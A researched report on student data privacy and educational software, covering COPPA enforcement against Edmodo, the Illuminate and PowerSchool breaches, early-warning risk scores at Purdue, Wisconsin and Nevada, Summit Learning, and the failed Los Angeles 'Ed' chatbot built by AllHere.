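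Any ministry could have used these methods for free before recommending a product. As of November 2021, Human Rights Watch had found no government that had technically evaluated the privacy of the products it recommended after the pandemic began. Ministries had relied on what vendors told them, and most of the products came at no direct cost. Families had no real way to refuse, because in many places the product was the only way to attend school.

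### Edmodo and the question of who asks the parents

In the United States, the clearest case of a company using children's school data for advertising ended in a 2023 order against Edmodo. Edmodo offered free and paid virtual classrooms where teachers could post materials and hold discussions. It collected students' names, email addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and identifiers that track a device over time, and it used the identifiers to show advertisements.

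The Federal Trade Commission alleged that this broke COPPA, since a school cannot consent to advertising on parents' behalf. Edmodo had also left teachers to get consent. When teachers signed up for the free service, Edmodo gave them a link to its terms but did not require them to open it. The terms wrongly stated that teachers were "solely" responsible for complying with COPPA. Until at least 2020, the company kept children's data indefinitely.

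The order came with a $6 million penalty, which the commission suspended because Edmodo could not pay. Edmodo had already stopped its US service during the investigation, so the order matters for its terms. It was the first commission order to forbid a company from making children hand over more data than an activity needs. It also required Edmodo to delete any models or algorithms built with children's data collected without proper consent. A company that trained an AI tutor on improperly collected conversations could therefore lose the tutor as well as the transcripts.

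The commission then amended the COPPA rule itself. It published the new version in April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply. The main changes are these:

- A company needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The commission gave advertising and the training of AI as examples of purposes that are not integral.
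- A company may not keep children's data indefinitely, and must publish a policy on how long it keeps them and why.
- A company must have a written security programme.
- Personal information now includes biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints, and government-issued identifiers.

The new rule did not change the basis for schools' power to consent, which is still the commission's guidance. The commission had proposed writing this power into the rule, with conditions. A vendor would have needed a written agreement with the school, and could have used children's data to run and improve the service the school had authorised, but not for other commercial purposes. The commission dropped this part of its proposal because the Department of Education was planning to revise its FERPA regulations, and the two sets of rules might have conflicted.

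Suppose a district buys an AI tutor for 11-year-olds, and the vendor wants to use their conversations to improve the tutor. The improvements would help future students but also make the product easier to sell, so it is hard to say whether the school's consent would cover this use. The abandoned proposal would have let the vendor use the conversations to improve that tutor but not for an unrelated product.

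### Illuminate Education

Edmodo had deliberately misused data. The two largest cases since then are about security, and in both an intruder gained access by logging in.

Illuminate Education sold software that schools used to track attendance, grades, behaviour and mental health. In late December 2021 a hacker got into its databases with the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the hacker accessed the records of 10.1 million students, including dates of birth, addresses and health-related information. A contractor had warned Illuminate about numerous security weaknesses in January 2020. The company had promised school systems that it would encrypt student data, but it stored data in plain text until at least January 2022. It also waited nearly two years to notify some of the districts, which together had more than 380,000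 students.

The Future of Privacy Forum acted first, removing Illuminate Education from its Student Privacy Pledge in August 2022. It had never removed a company before, according to THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022). The forum also referred the case to the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of California and New York.

Government penalties took three more years. On 6 November 2025 three states announced settlements worth $5.1 million in total, which Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025) breaks down:

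| State | Students affected | Payment | Payment per student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 3 million | $3.25 million | about $1.10 |
| New York | 1.7 million | $1.7 million | $1 |
| Connecticut | 28,610 | $150,000 | about $5.20 |

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) notes that these were the first enforcement actions under California's SOPIPA and Connecticut's student data privacy law. SOPIPA had been in force for almost ten years. The case concerned the duty to keep data reasonably secure, not the ban on selling data and targeting advertisements for which the law is best known.

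The Federal Trade Commission proposed its own order in December 2025, without a fine. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq called this a light touch, given that the hacker had unrestricted access for 13 days. There was no fine partly because the commission generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice and can seek penalties only if the company later breaks the order. After public comment, the commission finalised a stronger version in June 2026. The proposed order required Illuminate to delete data it no longer needed. The final order also forbids it to collect or keep data its services don't reasonably require, which makes data minimisation a binding duty for this one company.

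### PowerSchool

By 2024 PowerSchool had 18,000 districts and schools as customers, many of which used its student information system. Between August and December of that year, Matthew Lane, a Massachusetts college student, used stolen login credentials to enter the company's network and copied student and teacher data to a server he had leased in Ukraine. The company then received a demand for about $2.85 million in Bitcoin, with a threat to publish names, addresses, Social Security numbers, medical information, passwords and other data. *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) describes the theft and the demand without naming the victim, but PowerSchool confirmed to Global News that Lane was behind its breach.

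It is less clear whose login he used. K-12 Dive reported that it belonged to an employee, but students, teachers and districts are also suing Movate, an outside contractor, for negligent hiring and supervision, which suggests that they blame someone on Movate's staff. Outside support companies had access to PowerSchool's systems through its customer-support platform, so one login could open the records of many schools.

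The number of people affected is also uncertain. The best-known figure, more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, comes from the ransom threat, and extortionists have reason to exaggerate. The Record's *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers* gives 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers, at about 6,500 of PowerSchool's customers. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) gives a combined total of nearly 50 million students and teachers, in 4,700 districts. The stolen data varied from person to person because schools filled in different fields. Even the lowest figure is several times the number of students whose records inBloom hoped to hold.

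Texas sued PowerSchool in September 2025, and no court has yet tested the state's allegations. The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* alleges that PowerSchool kept student and teacher records in two unencrypted databases, although its agreements with schools promised encryption. The records included disability information, physicians' names, Social Security numbers and bus stops. On 10 September 2024, during the period when Lane was using the stolen credentials, PowerSchool published security advice recommending that customers limit administrative access and require a second proof of identity at login. The state also points out that PowerSchool advertised that it had signed the Student Privacy Pledge.

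The other legal consequences up to late 2026 are mixed:

- **Lane** pleaded guilty. In October 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14.1 million in restitution, which a 20-year-old is unlikely to be able to pay.
- **US class actions** continue in federal court. In March 2026 the judge allowed several claims against Movate to proceed, along with claims by one group of school districts.
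- **Canadian regulators** divided the blame. The federal privacy commissioner ended an investigation because PowerSchool had responded well enough and agreed to an independent security assessment, according to CP24 (2025).

The privacy commissioners of Ontario and Alberta looked at the schools as well as PowerSchool. According to a summary from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, they found that school bodies had no effective way to check whether the company was keeping its security promises. The schools had also let PowerSchool's support staff keep remote access for longer than a particular repair required. Reidenberg and colleagues had found the same weakness in American contracts in 2013, and it makes "direct control" look rather theoretical. A district with a signed contract, an encryption clause and a pledge certificate still could not see whether multi-factor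 authentication was switched on.

PowerSchool has also agreed to settle a class action over its college-planning software, Naviance, for $17.25 million, K-12 Dive reported. The case is unrelated to the breach, and the company denies breaking any law. As many as 10 million families could be eligible for a share of the money, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If all of them filed claims, each would get less than $2.

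### Does any rule cover how software treats a student?

Like FERPA and COPPA, the state laws and the orders govern who may hold student data, what holders may do with it and how well they must guard it, but not how well the software teaches. A few provisions concern students more directly.

SOPIPA lets a vendor build a profile of a student only for school purposes, which stops a tutoring company from working out what a child might buy. But if an AI tutor rates a girl as weak at fractions in September and gives her easier problems until June, it is using her profile for a school purpose. The law has no test of whether the rating was right or whether the easier problems helped her.

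The Edmodo order required the company to delete models because of how it had collected the training data. The order would have allowed the same model if it had been trained on properly collected data, regardless of how it behaved. The Federal Trade Commission's abandoned proposal on engagement would have come closer to regulating what a tutor is optimised for.

New York's Education Law 2-d comes nearest. It tells the state to set criteria for deciding whether a proposed use of student data "would benefit students and educational agencies", and the regulations made this a duty for districts. According to *New York Education Law Section 2D* (2020), a summary by the advocacy group Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, any use must benefit students, for example by improving achievement, empowering parents or making schools run more effectively. A district could use this duty to refuse an AI tutor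 if there was no evidence that it helps students.

This is not really a rule about teaching, though, because running a school more effectively counts as a benefit, so a tutor that only saved staff time might qualify. The district also applies the test to a proposed use, before its students have tried the software. In the invented example of Ana and Ben, the district could approve Ana's tutor because the vendor expected it to improve maths results, and the benefit test would not require anyone to compare her unaided test with Ben's afterwards.

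## 2013 to 2024: Student risk scores and personalised-learning software

The privacy laws did not require software to help students, but some developers published evidence that their software did. Purdue University in Indiana made one of the best-known claims, for Course Signals, an early warning system that used past students' records to estimate which current students were likely to fail. According to *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016), the estimate drew on students' backgrounds and their activity in the university's online learning platform. Each student saw the result as a traffic light, with green for a high chance of success in the course.

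### Course Signals and the students who stayed

In September 2013 a Purdue press release claimed that taking two classes with Course Signals raised graduation rates by 21%. Press reports also repeated a claim that Signals raised retention, the share of students who stayed for another year, from 83% to 97%. Matt Pistilli, a Purdue researcher, called two courses "the magic number". e-Literate's *68 Percent of Statistics Are Meaningless, Purdue University Edition* noted that Purdue had licensed the software to a company, SunGard. The claims therefore also helped to sell a product.

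Mike Caulfield, who wrote the education blog Hapgood, had been puzzling over the retention figures since 2012. In his 2013 post *Why the Course Signals Math Does Not Add Up*, he pointed out that, in the data he had seen, students with one Signals course were less likely to return than students with none, which would be odd if Signals helped. He suspected that Purdue had reversed cause and effect, and that students took more Signals courses because they stayed longer.

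Suppose 400 students start at a university where the traffic lights have no effect. Each term, a coin toss decides whether a student gets a Signals course. After the autumn term, 80 students leave for reasons unrelated to the coin toss. Of the 320 who stay for the spring, 90% return for a second year.

| Signals courses taken | Students | Left after autumn | Returned for second year | Retention |
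| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 120 | 40 | 72 | 60% |
| One | 200 | 40 | 144 | 72% |
| Two | 80 | 0 | 72 | 90% |

In the example, retention seems to rise from 60% to 90% as students take more Signals courses, even though the software had no effect. Students who left after autumn could not take a second Signals course, so the bottom row contains only students who had lasted the year. Hapgood's *A Simple, Less Mathematical Way to Understand the Course Signals Issue* (2013) proposes a better measure, which counts only students who finished the first year. That measure gives 90% in every row.

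Purdue's own figures pointed the same way. After Signals left its pilot stage in 2008, many more students took at least one Signals course. Caulfield compared students who entered in 2007 with those who entered in 2009 and found that the retention effect had "disappeared completely", according to Times Higher Education's *Student retention software comes under microscope*. A real benefit might have shrunk as less keen lecturers adopted the software, but it is hard to see why it would vanish. Alfred Essa of the publisher McGraw-Hill Education then built a simulation in which students received chocolates instead of Signals courses. e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears Meaningless* reports that simulated students with more chocolates also had higher retention.

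Caulfield's critique does not prove that Course Signals was useless, because it does not challenge Purdue's report of more As and Bs and fewer Ds and Fs. But the university was slow to defend or withdraw the retention figure. Michael Feldstein, who wrote for e-Literate, pressed the Purdue team for a response and got none, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *What the Course Signals "Kerfuffle" is About* (2013). In July 2014 National Public Radio was still repeating the rise from 83% to 97%, as Feldstein complained in *NPR and Missed (Course) Signals* (2014).

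### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS, in 2012. DEWS estimated how likely each child in the middle grades was to graduate from high school on time, and showed the results to school staff but not to students. Its models used more than 40 facts about the child and the school, including race, family income, test scores and school size. They were trained on data from five earlier year groups whose outcomes the state already knew.

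The department then turned each probability into a colour. It set a threshold of 78.5%, with a margin of error of about three points. Students below roughly 75.5% got a red label for high risk, students above roughly 81.5% got green, and those in between got yellow. About 11% of students were red and 6% yellow. High school counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which incoming students to look at first.

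Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated DEWS with nearly ten years of the state's data. They compared the labels of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether the students later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the green group did, against 83% of the yellow group and just under 70% of the red group. If you picked one student who graduated on time and one who did not, the score would rank them correctly about 80% of the time.

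In April 2023 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, published a much harsher account. *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (Townsend, 2023), a follow-up on the same site, reports the account's main finding that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. Both descriptions can be right, because most students graduate and so most warnings turn out to be false. Out of 1,000 typical eighth-graders, DEWS would have labelled about 110 red, of whom about 77 would have graduated on time, and about 830 green, of whom only about 25 would not have graduated on time. The Markup's figure therefore fits the red labels but not the system as a whole. A wrong red label does little harm when a counsellor treats it as a reason to check on a child, but a teacher who treats red labels as forecasts will misjudge most of the children who carry them.

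The Markup also found that DEWS was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic students than about White students, but Perdomo and colleagues found the scores more accurate for non-White students. The findings most likely differ because the two analyses measured different things. If a group has lower scores on average, a larger share of its eventual graduates will have been labelled red, even if the scores predict graduation reasonably well for that group.

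Perdomo and colleagues compared scores with actual graduation rates. The scores were too low for everybody, and most of all for White students. White students with a score of about 35 graduated on time about 80% of the time, as did non-White students with a score of about 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached those White students first, though the two groups were equally likely to graduate. Non-White students may therefore have been harmed both by more false alarms and by a lower place in the queue than their real risk justified.

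The state's guidance made this harder to notice. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* stated that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar earlier students had graduated on time. The true figure was closer to 80% for non-White students and higher still for White students.

### Did the red label help?

According to PBS Wisconsin, the department responded to the criticism by saying that DEWS used the past to predict the future so that schools could change course and help students in time. On this view, a wrong prediction may be a success, since the school may have stepped in. The defence therefore depends on whether schools stepped in and whether that worked.

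Perdomo and colleagues tested this using regression discontinuity, which compares students just on either side of a cut-off. Students who score just below the cut-off are practically the same as those who score just above it, but those below get a red label and priority for help. If they graduate more often, the label is probably the reason.

Moving from yellow to red was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in on-time graduation. The estimate was based on 1,888 students, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of nearly 12, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or slight harm. A gain of 5 points would be remarkable, since it equals the gap between a Wisconsin school with below-average graduation (the 35th percentile) and one near the top (the 85th). The result applies only to students near the cut-off, and a child with a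 score of 30 might have gained more or less.

The uncertainty also mattered legally. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, described an argument from Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group. A government body that treats people differently by race must have a compelling reason and use a method narrowly tailored to that reason. Preventing dropout sounds like a compelling reason, but using race to label students is hard to justify if the labels don't prevent dropout.

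On 12 October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores from schools' dashboards. In its letter to districts, the department called this a pause while it explored tools that would meet the needs of staff and students. It did not mention race or accuracy.

### Accurate prediction and useful intervention

A risk score estimates how likely a student is to drop out, but a school deciding whom to help needs to know how much its help would improve each student's chances. Suppose a counsellor has one place left in a tutoring programme and must choose between a boy with a 40% chance of graduating because he works nights to support his family and a girl with a 70% chance because she is failing algebra. Even with perfectly accurate scores, ranking by risk would give the place to the boy, though tutoring might do little for him and might be all the girl needs.

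Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that officials should judge predictive systems by the outcomes that follow, not by their predictions. A perfect tool changes nothing if staff ignore it, and even a poor one might help if it makes them look at each student's file.

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. They trained a second model only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average test scores, and compared the 11% of students it rated riskiest with the 11% rated riskiest by a model that also used personal data. In the first group 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% in the second. They argue that the difference hardly matters. If help raises any student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it does the same good in either group, because few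 students in either were certain to graduate anyway.

This argument assumes that the help works equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. The school-level method also misses struggling students in successful districts, about 10% of the total by the paper's count. But it needs far less personal data, and it points to remedies that labelling individual students cannot trigger, such as smaller classes. Five of the state's roughly 500 high schools produced 10% of its dropouts. The paper cautions against applying the result to places that may differ greatly from Wisconsin socially and geographically, such as New York City.

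Randomised trials of early warning systems have had mixed results. One, run by the US Department of Education in 73 schools, found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no change in suspensions or low grades. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the programme as a whole, so it does not show how much the predictions added to the advisers' work.

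### Nevada's score

Nevada used to give schools extra funding for every low-income student. In its 2023 education budget, the state switched to basing this funding on a risk score from Infinite Campus, the vendor whose software already held its student records. *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*, a 2024 New York Times report reprinted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, says the number of students counted as at risk fell from more than 270,000 to under 65,000.

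The vendor's model uses about 75 facts about a student, including grades, unexcused absences, the number of parents at home and how often a guardian logs on to the school's website, to calculate a "GRAD score" between 50 and 150. A low score means a low chance of graduating on time. For each student counted as at risk, a district gets an extra 35 cents per dollar of basic funding (Education Week, 2024). That came to $3,294 in the 2025 fiscal year, about ten times the earlier rate.

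The number fell because the state decided to count only the fifth of students with the lowest scores, not because there was evidence that 200,000 children were doing well. The total would have been much the same however many children needed help. Schools receive money for English learners and students in special education under other headings, which reduced the total further. The advocacy group Educate Nevada Now (2024) testified that officials had "worked backwards" from the number of students they wanted to serve, and that the vendor had advertised how easily the cut-off could be moved. Choosing a fifth had some basis, since about one in five Nevada students fails to graduate on time. Officials also argued that the old system had spread the money too thinly to help anyone.

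Some schools lost a lot of funding. At Mater Academy, a group of three charter schools (publicly funded but privately run) near Las Vegas, the number of students counted as at-risk fell from well over 2,000 to 70. Another charter school had more than 250 low-income children, about a dozen of them homeless, but none were counted as at-risk. Mater's executive director, Renee Fairless, said the formula penalised her for the tutoring and food parcels that kept students on track. She had a point, because a school that lowers its students' risk also lowers its funding. Carson City did better because the higher funding rate more than made up for the students it lost from the count.

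### Why outsiders could not check Nevada's score

Infinite Campus let districts see their students' scores and published the list of factors, but it kept the weight of each factor secret as proprietary information. According to Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*, school leaders told a state legislator that they therefore could not work out which students counted as at risk or what support would help. The Nevada Independent reported that some principals did not know what the 75 factors were, so they may have left some blank and lost money as a result.

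In its first year, the model used race, gender and country of birth. The company's founder, Charlie Kratsch, said it removed them "under political pressure". Because the company kept the weights secret, nobody outside it could tell how much those three factors had mattered, or whether others, such as the language spoken at home, now served as proxies for them.

*Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the state by the research organisation WestEd, came closest to an outside check. It found that 60% of students marked as at risk were at the lowest level in English, compared with 26% of other students. But the model uses grades and test scores as inputs, so some agreement was inevitable. The report's claim that the score is more precise than older measures of need rests on its stated assumption that the algorithm is accurate. A proper check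 would have compared students' past risk scores with whether they later graduated, as Perdomo and colleagues did in Wisconsin.

The analysis also found that the score was unstable. Of the students classed as at-risk in 2022/23, 27% lost that status a year later because their scores had changed. If the state had used enrolment in poverty programmes instead, the figure would have been 12%. Washoe County, which includes Reno, lost more than a third of its at-risk students in one year. Because each year's funding depends on the previous October's count, a school may receive money for a child who no longer qualifies or who has left.

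The best evidence of benefit in the WestEd study comes from the extra support Nevada gives to schools with the lowest rating, one star, and has little to do with the GRAD score. The researchers compared schools that had only just received one star with schools that had narrowly avoided it. In Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, the support raised maths scores by about a third of a standard deviation, a large effect for a school programme. Students with low GRAD scores gained less than their classmates. According to the Nevada Department of Education's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025), the state's school funding commission responded by asking for a simpler, public index with fewer variables that could match the score's accuracy.

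### Summit Learning

Summit Learning was a platform for teaching lessons. Summit Public Schools, a charter network in California and Washington State, built it with Facebook engineers. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic company of Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, later supported it. Other schools could use it for free, and about 380 were doing so by 2019. Students worked through online material at their own pace, took short quizzes when they felt ready and did longer projects. Each student was also supposed to meet a teacher for about ten minutes a week.

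In November 2018 students at the Secondary School for Journalism in Brooklyn walked out over the Summit platform. Two of them, Akila Robinson and Kelly Hernandez, wrote an open letter to Zuckerberg that the Washington Post published. They complained of long hours at a screen, little help from teachers and quizzes that were easy to cheat on. They also objected that the platform held details such as their grades, disabilities and suspensions without their permission. Summit said it did not sell student data.

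The New York Times reported in April 2019 on a similar revolt in two Kansas towns, Wellington and McPherson, where families blamed the program for headaches, hand cramps and anxiety. Parents reported these symptoms, and nobody measured whether the software caused them. In a district survey in McPherson, 77% of the middle-school parents who replied said they would rather their child were not in a class that used the software.

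Diane Tavenner, who ran Summit, answered that some people do not want schools to change. Summit also pointed to its own charter schools, where it said nearly all graduates got into a four-year college and finished college at about twice the national rate. This evidence is weak for the same reason as Purdue's, since families choose to apply to a charter school. Summit had also designed its own schools around the method, while a district in Kansas got the software and some training.

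In 2016 Summit paid researchers at Harvard to design an independent study that could have tested its claims, but then chose not to go ahead with it. In 2020 the National Education Policy Center, a frequent critic of charter schools, reported that it had found no convincing evidence for those claims and warned of risks to students' privacy.

### Tests that nobody ran and results that nobody could contest

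Each of these systems would have been fairly easy to test. Purdue could have randomly chosen which sections of a large course used Signals. Wisconsin could have given red labels at random to some students near its cut-off, which would have produced far more certain results than comparing students afterwards. Nevada could have moved its districts to the new score in two groups a year apart. New York had missed a similar chance with ARIS, which cost far more. The people best placed to run these tests had usually already told the public that the system worked, and no rule required them to check. Researchers have since begun running randomised trials of AI tutors.

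Families had even less power than researchers. Townsend, a Black student from a Milwaukee suburb, learned about DEWS in her junior year only because a reporter for The Markup contacted her, so she could not have disputed her label before then. In Nevada, a parent who spots a wrongly recorded absence can use FERPA to have it corrected, but cannot learn how much the correction changes the child's score. Because the money goes to the district, the family may never see what an error cost. Parents in Kansas could see how Summit was changing their children's school day, but some decided that the only way to refuse it was to move their children to another school.

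## 2024 to 2026: Los Angeles's Ed chatbot and South Korea's AI textbooks

The Los Angeles school district's Whole Child platform, launched in 2019, gathers student records in one place so that teachers can follow each child's progress. In July 2023 the district hired AllHere, a Boston start-up, to build Ed, a chatbot that would draw on such records and talk to students and parents. The district switched Ed off less than a year after hiring the company. South Korea began a much larger project in March 2025, when it put AI textbooks into schools across the country. Five months later its parliament took away their status as textbooks.

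### What Los Angeles bought

AllHere had never built anything like Ed. Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former charter school teacher, founded the company in 2016, and its main product sent parents text messages meant to reduce absences, according to Keierleber (2024) in *Whistleblower*. The company had raised $12 million from investors and employed about 50 people. Its earlier customers included Miami-Dade, the Florida district that Alberto Carvalho ran before he became superintendent in Los Angeles in 2022. Government Technology's *AI Company Collected $1.6M from Miami-Dade Schools Before Bankruptcy* describes that contract.

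The Los Angeles deal was worth up to $6 million over five years, according to Education Week (2024), though later reports put it at $6.2 million. Some terms favored the district. AllHere worked as a consultant, so the district owned the chatbot and would receive a 2% royalty if other districts used it. AllHere also had to follow the district's information security policies.

How the district chose AllHere is less clear. *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026) reports a calendar invitation for a meeting on 18 January 2023 between top district leaders, Smith-Griffin and a consultant who was a close friend of Carvalho. The invitation doesn't show what anyone discussed, and vendors often meet officials before a sale. Carvalho has denied any personal involvement in the choice.

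He presented Ed to the public on 20 March 2024. According to The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024), he told parents and students that no other technology could deliver on its promise in real time, and added, "We know it will succeed". At a conference in April he said Ed would speak 100 languages and turn a system of 540,000 students into 540,000 "schools of one".

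The software's instructions were more modest: it was to act as a "friendly, concise customer support agent" and use language a third grader could understand. Parents could ask about a child's maths grade, attendance or school transport. Ed was therefore closer to a help desk with access to student records than to an AI tutor, and the district could have judged it by simple measures, such as how many families used it and how often it answered correctly.

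The district did not publish such measures. It had planned to introduce Ed in phases, starting with its 100 "priority schools", according to LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*. After the project stopped, a spokesperson refused to tell The Markup how the chatbot had performed or how many people had used it.

### The vendor fails

On 14 June 2024, less than three months after the launch, AllHere announced on its website that it had furloughed most of its staff because of its "current financial position". Smith-Griffin had left. The district said it had removed the chatbot because AllHere's employees could no longer supervise it, and that it would bring the chatbot back only when there was again a "human in the loop".

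It is unclear exactly when Ed went offline. In late June, a district spokesperson said Ed would continue to serve families. A few days later, the district told the Los Angeles Times that it had unplugged the chatbot on 14 June (*LAUSD's highly touted AI chatbot to help students fails to deliver*, 2024). The 74, the education news site that broke much of the story, asked for documents showing the date and got no reply.

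The district had paid AllHere about $3 million, roughly half the contract's maximum. The money also bought a portal that gathered school information and links for families, which the district kept running without the chatbot. The loss was small compared with those from ARIS or inBloom, partly because the district had not paid for all five years in advance. But the district had made a live service for children depend on a company that could suddenly stop paying its staff.

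### What happened when someone typed "Hello"

AllHere laid off Chris Whiteley, its senior director of software engineering, in April 2024. He then warned the district, its inspector general and state education officials that Ed mishandled student data. He said none of them answered, so he went to The 74.

His account concerns the prompt, which is the text that a program sends to a language model. A model such as the one behind ChatGPT knows nothing about a particular child's grades, so a chatbot that answers questions about them has to look them up and include them in the prompt. There is nothing improper about that. Whiteley's complaint was about how much Ed included. Put in order, his allegations and the documents reported by The 74 describe this sequence:

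1. A parent or student signed in, which told the software whose records to use.
2. The person typed a message, such as "Hello".
3. The software collected the student's personal information, whether or not the message called for it. Its sources, according to the contract, included attendance, grades, test results, parents' contact details, demographic data and a system that tracks special education services.
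4. If the family had several children in the district, the software processed the data of all of them.
5. It put this information into the prompt and sent it to a Microsoft service connected to ChatGPT. Seven out of eight requests went to servers in other countries, among them Japan, Sweden and Australia.
6. Other companies that handled the prompt logged the data.
7. The reply went back to the family. When the message was simply "Hello", the reply contained the student's grades, progress toward graduation and other personal details.

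The parent in this example was entitled to see those grades, so the reply didn't show records to the wrong person. The danger was in the fifth and sixth steps, where a greeting led the system to send a child's records to companies that had no use for them. Each copy gave hackers another chance to steal the records, and the family couldn't see the copies or stop them from being made.

Keierleber (2024), in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*, gives another of Whiteley's examples. If a mother of ten asked about her youngest son's timetable, Ed would process data about all ten children. The difference between what such questions need and what Ed allegedly used is easy to set out:

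| Message | Data needed | Data allegedly processed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Hello" | None | The student's grades, graduation progress and other details |
| "What grade does my child have in math?" | One grade for one child | Personal information for every child in the household |
| A question about the youngest son's timetable | One child's timetable | Personal information for all ten children |

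A better design would first work out what the person was asking, then fetch only the matching field for the right child. This takes more work because someone has to build and test a rule for each kind of question. Sending everything is quicker to build and can handle questions nobody planned for, which may be why a company in a hurry would do it. Whiteley said, "The product worked, right, but it worked by cheating."

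The contract addressed sensitive data mainly by requiring the chatbot to detect confidential information in what people typed and to discourage them from sharing it. By Whiteley's account, the software added private details itself, so parents gained little by not typing any. The district had also issued a policy that April telling officials not to share confidential information with AI tools.

### How the district answered

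The district never accepted Whiteley's account, but its public replies mostly addressed related questions instead of his allegations. It said that it took the concerns seriously and that its contract barred AllHere from *storing* student data outside the United States without written consent. Whiteley had alleged that foreign servers *processed* the data and that other companies logged it, and a contract clause can't show what the software did.

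The district more firmly denied that AllHere was connected to a separate incident. In June 2024 a hacker offered to sell records that he claimed to have stolen from Los Angeles schools. The district said that one of its vendors had stored the compromised data with Snowflake, the cloud company that also hosted the Whole Child platform, and that its investigation had found no connection to AllHere. It added that there was no "direct integration" between Whole Child and AllHere because the district processed the data internally before passing them on. But the contract called for Ed to "seamlessly integrate" with Whole Child data. Both could be true if the district prepared a copy for AllHere, but then the district itself would have chosen how much data to share.

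Whiteley had reasons to think badly of AllHere, which had laid him off and was, by his description, an abusive place to work. But he showed The 74 source code that supported his claim about the foreign servers, and the "Hello" example is specific enough that the district could have refuted it by releasing a sample prompt, so his account is probably broadly right. The evidence is weaker for the seven-in-eight figure and the extent of the logging, since no independent auditor has published a check of the system.

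The inspector general's office interviewed Whiteley on 2 July 2024, the day after The 74 published his allegations. Press reports from 2026 on the wider scandal mention no findings from that office about student data. Carvalho had promised a task force to examine what went wrong, but Education Week (2026) reported that there had been no public announcements about it by early 2026.

### The fraud charge and the superintendent's departure

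AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. In November federal prosecutors in New York charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, as the US Department of Justice announced in *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). Prosecutors say she defrauded her investors, not the school district, by greatly overstating the company's revenue and falsely claiming large school systems as customers. She has pleaded not guilty.

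On 25 February 2026, FBI agents searched Carvalho's home and office. They also searched the Florida home of Debra Kerr, an education sales consultant who had represented AllHere. She had told the bankruptcy court that the company owed her $630,000 for helping to win the Los Angeles contract. That would be about a tenth of the contract's value. She had known Carvalho, the district's superintendent, for years. Neither had been charged when Blume, Winton and Mejia (2026) published *LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office* in March. People who had read the search warrant told the reporters that it concerned AllHere, though the authorities have not said so publicly.

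The school board voted 7 to 0 to put Carvalho on paid leave, and he resigned on 21 June. LAist's *Newly-released letters show L.A. school board moved to fire Alberto Carvalho* (2026) reported that the board had been preparing to dismiss him. In a letter dated 8 June, its president accused him of breaking district rules in over a dozen ways, some of which allegedly also broke state law. One accusation was that he had accepted $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from AllHere to speak at a conference and had attended dinners with the company while the district was choosing a vendor.

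Carvalho denies wrongdoing. His lawyers called the letter a "political hit job" and said that his trips were public and that he had often discussed them with the district's general counsel. The board had unanimously renewed his contract in September 2025, long after AllHere's collapse. On 3 August the district released an investigation report that, according to his lawyers, found no evidence that he had broken federal law in his dealings with AllHere or any other vendor. That finding would not settle whether he broke the district's rules on gifts.

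Prosecutors had still not charged Carvalho by late June, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026). No later report of a charge against him or a verdict on Smith-Griffin has appeared. None of this bears on whether Ed misused student data, since acquitting Smith-Griffin of deceiving investors would not change what the prompts contained.

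### What became of the data

On 28 June 2024 the district said that student data in the Ed platform would keep the same protections "regardless of what happens to AllHere as a company". That describes the rules, but it is harder to say who could enforce them. Data on the district's own systems were probably as safe as before. Copies held by AllHere or in other companies' logs may have been less safe. The trustee who takes over a bankrupt company's property usually has little money and few staff who know what is on the servers.

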